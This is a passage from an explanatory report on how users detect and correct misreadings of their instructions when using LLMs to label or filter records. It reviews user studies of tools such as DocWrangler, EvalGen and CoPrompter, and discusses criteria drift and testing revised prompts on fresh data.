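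*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the entropy measure to written rules for AI systems. A set of "reasonable interpreters" judges whether a case complies with a rule, and high entropy in their judgments suggests the rule is underspecified. One of the paper's two remedies is to revise the rule so that the interpreters agree more often. Agreement shows the wording is clear, but the manager still has to check that it expresses the rule she wants.

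### Ambiguities that depend on one another

Settling one ambiguity can uncover another. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with two linked ambiguities, where a different answer to the first changes or removes the second. In one example, a user asks which sports coaches had "disappointing seasons", which could mean a losing record overall or a poor record in away games. If the user means a losing record overall, they still have to say whether to count the team's whole season or only the games under that coach.

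The researchers built 1,542 conversations, three for each of 514 database queries. In each set, one conversation contained a linked ambiguity, another a change of mind by the user, and the third both. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could ask a simulated user for clarification before writing a query.

In conversations that contained only the linked ambiguity, every model asked about both ambiguities less than 5% of the time, and about the first 5.6% to 36.2% of the time. Even when the researchers supplied the answer to the first question, the models asked the second only 1.2% to 13.8% of the time. Asking for clarification more often didn't lead models to raise both ambiguities more often. Claude asked in 9.7% of conversations and Qwen2.5-72B in 60.1%, but each raised both ambiguities in about 1% or fewer.

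Ambiguities that the models left unresolved affected their final answers. In the coaching example, the user meant the team's whole season, but Claude and Llama 3.3 70B counted only the games under each coach, without asking. When the user then asked for all years instead of 2000 to 2010, both models correctly removed the date limit but still counted only the games under each coach, so their first and final queries were both wrong.

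The overall results follow the same pattern. When a linked ambiguity came before the change of mind, the models recognised the change almost as often (within 5 points), but they got the revised query right 6 to 12 points less often, even though the correct query was the same. Some of this drop may come from the longer conversations. The study also counts a query as wrong when it follows the other reasonable reading. This is a harsh test of skill, but it reflects what a user with a definite meaning would experience. All 12 models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

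In the manager's instruction, "late" could mean later than the customer expected or later than the date the shop promised. If she chooses the promised date, she then has to decide which date counts when the shop has emailed the customer a new one. A list of readings of her original instruction may not cover that second choice. After she picks a reading, she should revise the instruction, have the model generate readings of the new version, and repeat until a round produces no disagreements that matter to her.

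### How the cost grows

Generating the list takes only a call or two, however many records there are. The cost comes from applying the readings:

calls = readings × records × runs per reading

| Plan for three readings | Calls |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 messages, five runs each | 150,000 |
| A sample of 300, five runs each | 4,500 |
| A sample of 300, one run each, then four more runs for the 13 or so disagreements | About 1,056 |

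The cheapest plan costs about a tenth as much as the manager's original run of 10,000 calls. It can miss a message if the readings happened to give the same result for it the first time, but similar messages in the sample should reveal the same question.

Testing combinations of choices costs more. If fees, damage, drivers and resolved complaints can each be included or excluded, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, and running each one once on 300 messages takes 4,800 calls. The manager can instead test one basic reading and four others that each change a single choice, which takes 1,500 calls. This saves money but won't show how two choices interact, for example when a customer complains about both a fee and damage.

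### Choosing which disagreements to show

The manager shouldn't have to read every disagreement, because most repeat the same few questions. The program can group records by their pattern of labels and show her one or two from each group. With perfect labelling, her 10,000 messages would divide as follows.

| Narrow | Middle | Broad | Messages | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 800 | Late or missing parcels |
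| No | Yes | Yes | 250 | Damaged goods |
| No | No | Yes | 190 | Fees and drivers |
| No | No | No | 8,760 | Everything else |

The ambiguity score can help to order the groups. If the manager follows one of the listed readings, the score equals the information her label would give, on average, about which reading she means. With four equally likely readings, a record that splits them two against two scores 1 bit, and one that splits them three against one scores 0.81 bits. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to resolve ambiguous database questions.

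Yang and colleagues choose between clarifying questions in a similar way. They simulate an answer to each candidate question and keep the one that reduces the entropy most. Without this step, the share of questions that addressed the right missing detail fell from 55.2% to 43.1% on ClariLM-test.

In the manager's case, damaged goods and the group with fees and drivers both score 0.92 bits, because each splits the three readings two against one. She can break the tie by number of messages, which puts damaged goods first. A disagreement that affects five messages can wait, unless they are especially important.

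One pattern can cover two separate questions. Fees and drivers share a row because every reading either includes both or excludes both. As with a merged cluster, the manager can read more random examples from the group or add a reading that includes fees but not drivers.

Differences that don't affect the result can usually be left out. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with vague descriptions of planning problems, treats an error as fixable without the user's help if every plausible interpretation implies the same correction. But readings that give the same result on today's data may give different results later. In an example from *AskWise* (2026), a shop has three completed orders worth $100 in total and a pending order with no recorded amount. Its revenue is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the pending order is later recorded as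 $50, revenue is $150 if pending orders count and $100 if they don't. For a filter that will run every month, the manager should add a few invented messages to the sample to cover cases that haven't come up yet.

She should also label some messages on which all the readings agree. If every reading flags a message about a parcel that was one day late and she wouldn't count it, the list of readings is missing her rule, and she will have to write it herself.

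## How users find and correct a misreading in practice

The shop manager may still have to write the missing rule herself after reading some of the filter's outputs. Researchers have watched people do this kind of work, though mostly in short sessions with older models. Participants found many ways to see what a model had done, but it is less clear that their corrections improved the results.

### How people used DocWrangler

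*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* reports a study of ten people using DocWrangler, an editor in which users build a pipeline step by step and see the results in a spreadsheet beside the pipeline. Each column has a chart of its values above it, such as a bar for each category. Users can try a step on a few records, open the exact prompt for any record, and search the source text.

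The researchers recruited the participants from an online community for DocETL, the system that runs the pipelines. After a 15-minute demonstration, each person spent at least 40 minutes on set tasks while thinking aloud. Six participants analysed transcripts of medical visits, two analysed presidential debates, and two brought their own documents.

The users all started by writing an instruction rather than reading the documents, perhaps partly because they had so little time. They then ran the instruction, looked at the results and revised it.

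Several participants added columns they didn't need in the final result, just to check whether the model had understood what they meant. Two added a "reasoning" column, which one said would "force the LLM to explain its process". One of these two, who was studying privacy policies, also added a yes-or-no column to filter the table by whether each policy mentioned the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A doctor noticed that "back pain" kept appearing in the outputs, read those passages in the transcripts, and wrote notes for the model on the difference between acute and chronic pain.

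Six participants turned an open question into categories. One wanted to know how much patients trusted their doctors and began with a written summary of each visit. Summaries are hard to compare, so the participant added a true-or-false "trust" column, but its chart showed that every record was "true". The participant then replaced the column with a five-point scale. Most scores were still high, but some were low. The participant compared records from both groups and wrote notes on the signs of low trust, such as stuttering.

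The column in which every value was "true" may have been correct, and the study didn't check the five-point scores against anyone's reading of the visits. The scale helped by giving the participant a reason to read particular records.

Searching the source text was less reliable. The model listed "muscle aches" as one patient's symptom, but those words appeared in the transcript only in the doctor's question.

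### From a note to a new instruction

DocWrangler lets users attach a note to any output. It stores each note with the step and column it refers to, and an optional colour. When the user clicks "Improve", it sends a language model (GPT-4o mini in the study) the current instruction, the output format, some sample documents, the notes with the documents they refer to, and brief advice on writing prompts. The model returns a revised instruction with the changes highlighted. The user can edit it, ask for another version or go back to an earlier one.

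The paper illustrates this with a scenario about "discomfort level", in which the analyst writes a note that the level should describe how comfortable the patient seems from their behaviour, not their physical symptoms. The revised instruction includes this distinction and lists some behavioural signs. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such revisions work.

The model that rewrites the instruction can also misread the note, so the user needs to check the highlighted changes. When the material is too long, the program cuts text from the middle of the sample documents, which may remove the passage that prompted the note.

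The researchers also analysed more than 1,500 pipeline runs from two months of public use. They compared versions of a pipeline that users had made within five minutes of each other.

| Change between versions | Share |
|---|---|
| Pipeline became more complex | 53% |
| Pipeline became simpler | 18% |
| Same steps, with only the instructions or output format changed | 29% |
| Instructions became more specific | 47% |
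| Instructions became simpler | 16% |
| Instructions kept a similar level of detail | 37% |

The researchers did their analysis with DocWrangler and GPT-4o and checked 50 of the results by hand, so the percentages may reflect some misreadings.

Public users asked for a revised instruction 150 times, and more than half of those requests included no notes. One user had the model expand "Extract the information from the ledger" into ten lines of requirements. This can save a lot of typing, but without notes the model has to guess the missing requirements, and a detailed guess may look more deliberate than a vague instruction.

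### Limits of the DocWrangler evidence

All ten participants found DocWrangler useful, and their median rating for ease of use was 6.5 out of 7. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that participants did better with it than they would have with a spreadsheet and a text editor. It also didn't count the misreadings, how many of them participants caught, or how many corrections worked. The usage records show that people changed their instructions, but not whether the new versions were more accurate.

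A stronger test would plant known misreadings and have each person look for them with two tools. *Evalet* (2025) used part of this design. Ten people used two interfaces to review a model's evaluations of short stories and advertisements, with set periods for finding problems and correcting the evaluations.

The DocWrangler participants were also comfortable with technology and had all used language models before. Most of the public pipelines ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model. Newer models may make fewer of the errors the participants found.

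### Criteria drift

Some DocWrangler participants discovered what they wanted only after seeing output that wasn't it. One asked for patients' symptoms and got separate entries for pain when lying down, pain when sleeping and pain under pressure, then realised that they wanted one entry for pain, with the variants in brackets. Data People Group's *Interactive LLM-Powered Data Processing with DocWrangler*, written by the tool's developers, gives a similar example. A request for common complaints could return "password reset email never arrived" or "account access problems", and users often don't know which level of detail they prefer until they see results.

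Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term "criteria drift" for this. They were testing EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks. It scores the match as

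alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

where c is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and f is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject.

Nine people who built software with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or organisations without treating hashtags as names.

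Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they marked outputs. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first rejected any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Several participants changed their earlier marks.

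Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character. The check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading would not have fixed this, because every version of the check looked for "#".

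Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. The manager using the delivery filter, for example, may not yet have decided whether messages about parcels left with a neighbour should count. Until she does, flagging them doesn't break any rule of hers. If she decides they don't count, those flags become errors, and she may also need to relabel messages she labelled earlier.

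Criteria may never settle. The researchers doubted that a longer session would have been enough, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, which keeps hearing new cases. A shop receives a narrower range of complaints, so the manager will probably change her rule less often as she reads more of them.

Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than noise. Judging a research idea is much vaguer than labelling a delivery complaint,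 but the manager can measure her own consistency by relabelling 20 old messages without looking at her first answers.

People may also change their minds when they use the results. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's responses again about 44 hours later, and some revised their ratings because they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. The manager might notice a gap in her rule only when a colleague questions her report.

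### Adapting to the model's output

When criteria drift, users may be learning what they want, or they may be accepting whatever the model produced. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examined this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used the services of such professionals. Each person read three requests, such as one for dietary advice, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three model responses to each request and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

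Some of the later criteria drew on expert knowledge. A dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after one response recommended both. She already knew they were unsuitable but hadn't thought to exclude them until she saw the response.

Other criteria followed the responses more closely. After one response opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required responses to say this right away. Before seeing the responses, neither the dietitians nor the mathematics teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Across all the groups, including the models, the later criteria became more alike and often described features of the responses.

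Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people fit their standards too closely to a few examples. A preference for bullet points may be real even if people think of it only after seeing a bulleted response. Their study can't settle the question because nobody wrote a second set of criteria without seeing the responses, and the researchers didn't test whether the later criteria were better for judging new responses.

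One proposed workflow has several stages. Experts first write criteria from the request alone, and language models draft routine checks before seeing any outputs. Experts later examine the outputs slowly for errors and omissions, while ordinary users comment on clarity and layout during usability tests. No one has yet tested the whole workflow in practice.

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model's explanations can influence its users. In the study, 20 people wrote and revised instructions for GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. Each person wanted the labels to match their own judgement, so the researchers expected people to differ. At the end, everyone labelled 50 tweets by hand. People who had seen GPT-4o's explanations agreed with one another more (a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and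 1 is perfect agreement) than people who hadn't (0.19).

The researchers suggest that the explanations made people more likely to agree with the model. However, the groups had only 8 and 12 members, and two of the 12 had turned off the explanations they were offered, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

If the filter keeps flagging wet boxes with sensible reasons, the manager may start to feel that damaged goods belong in the count. That is a useful discovery if the report is about the courier's general performance. But if she needs to know how many parcels were late, the filter's output has led her to count the wrong thing. Writing down the report's purpose in advance gives her some protection against this and also helps with spot checks.

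### Checking an instruction part by part

CoPrompter, a tool from Adobe, breaks an instruction into individual requirements so that users can see which ones the model fails to meet (Joshi, Shahid et al., 2024). The researchers first surveyed 28 people who wrote prompts for work. Most needed more than ten attempts and read more than 40 responses before they were satisfied with a prompt.

The tool turns each requirement into a question with an expected answer, which the user can edit. It marks some requirements as subjective and offers several readings of them, with a good and a bad example of each. A "concise summary", for instance, could mean two or three lines in one setting and 10 to 15 in another. The tool then generates several responses and scores each one on every question, using ordinary code for word counts and GPT-4o for most other checks. The score for one requirement is

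alignment = (responses that match the expected answer / all responses) × 100%

DocWrangler's notes cover what a user happened to notice, whereas CoPrompter checks every response against every listed requirement. The manager could check the delivery filter in a similar way by applying the question "Does the customer say that a parcel is late or missing?" to each flagged message. If every answer were correct, the share of yes answers would equal the filter's precision of 63%, which would help the manager find the problem.

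Eight prompt writers tried CoPrompter in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes, using article-writing instructions that contained 12 to 20 requirements. Seeing the requirements as a list helped several of them notice missing or badly worded ones. One replaced a question about whether an article engaged photographers "from all ages and backgrounds" with a more specific one about features for older and younger photographers.

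The participants said in interviews that the tool was better than their usual methods, but Joshi and colleagues didn't have anyone do the same task both ways or measure how many misreadings each method found. The tool's questions also come from the user's instruction, so they can share its ambiguity, like other checks derived from a prompt. The tool would expose the fee complaints only if a suggested reading, or reviewing the list, made the manager think of the exclusion.

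### The correction loop

These tools support different parts of a process that the manager could also carry out in a spreadsheet.

1. Confirm the misreading on examples.
2. Revise the definition, or add or change the examples in the prompt.
3. Run the new version on the same records.
4. Read the records whose labels changed.
5. Test the new version on records that played no part in the revision.

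To confirm the misreading, she could take 30 flagged and 30 unflagged messages, shuffle them, hide the labels and judge for herself whether each one should be flagged. About 11 of the flagged messages would be ones she didn't want flagged, and she could see what they have in common.

One bad label is not enough evidence to rewrite an instruction. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which inexperienced users overgeneralised from single failures and abandoned prompts that may have been good. In the study of COVID tweets, labels became more accurate for six of the ten people who received 50 labelled tweets per round and for three of the ten who received 10. This suggests that larger samples help, but with such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

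When revising the prompt, the manager should write the exclusion and check that every example agrees with it. Fuller prompts corrected only about a third of the errors in the earlier tests on toxic language, and labelled examples sometimes had more influence than the definition. Automatic tools may not help much when she has only a few examples. He and colleagues gave participants' prompts and examples to DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. With an average of 11 examples per person, its four methods reached about 53% accuracy, slightly below the 54.6% from the participants' own final prompts.

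She should then run both versions on the same messages, as with her earlier edit about fees, and look for unintended changes to the labels. Participants in the CoPrompter study said that fixing one instruction could break another, and participants in the DocWrangler and EvalGen studies asked for a way to see what had changed between versions. None of the three studies measured whether comparing versions leads to better corrections. The main evidence for doing so is the earlier finding that a new definition can break as many labels as it fixes.

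### Testing on fresh records

Participants in the study of COVID tweets skipped the last step, revising their instructions at least four times without any hand-labelled tweets to check them against. The researchers then scored every version against the 50 tweets that each participant labelled at the end.

| Measure | First instruction | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.2% | 55.3% |
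| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.782 | 0.810 |

Accuracy rose for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Yet they rated the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 on whether it had helped them improve their prompts.

With 50 tweets, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so many of the individual rises and falls may be noise. The average over 20 people is more reliable, and it barely changed. The task was harder than most yes-or-no filters because people had to match their own sense of how positive a tweet was on a five-point scale. A newer model might respond better to the revisions. Still, the result is good evidence that a user's feeling of progress can't replace a test.

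He et al. recommend labelling 50 to 100 records before writing the first instruction. The tool could hide these records and show only the score, so that the records don't limit how the user's ideas develop. The proposal is sensible, but they didn't test whether it would have improved the participants' results.

The manager can keep her test small by drawing mostly on messages the filter flagged. The 130 fee complaints make up 10.8% of those messages but only 1.3% of all messages. The earlier rule of thumb of 8/p records means she would need about 74 flagged messages to detect that the new wording fixes the problem, compared with about 615 random ones. She should also test some messages the filter didn't flag, because a new exclusion may remove complaints she wants.

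Criteria drift complicates this step. If she changes her rule because of a test message about a neighbour, she can't use that message to test the new rule and needs fresh ones. She should also relabel any earlier messages that the new rule affects.

Data People Group advises users to keep taking notes until they stop learning anything new about the data or the model. The manager can measure this more precisely by counting the fresh messages she reads without having to change her rule. If 60 random messages raise no new question, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such messages would, since 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05. She should draw them from messages that mention a delivery or an order, because she would learn very little from 60 questions about lamps.
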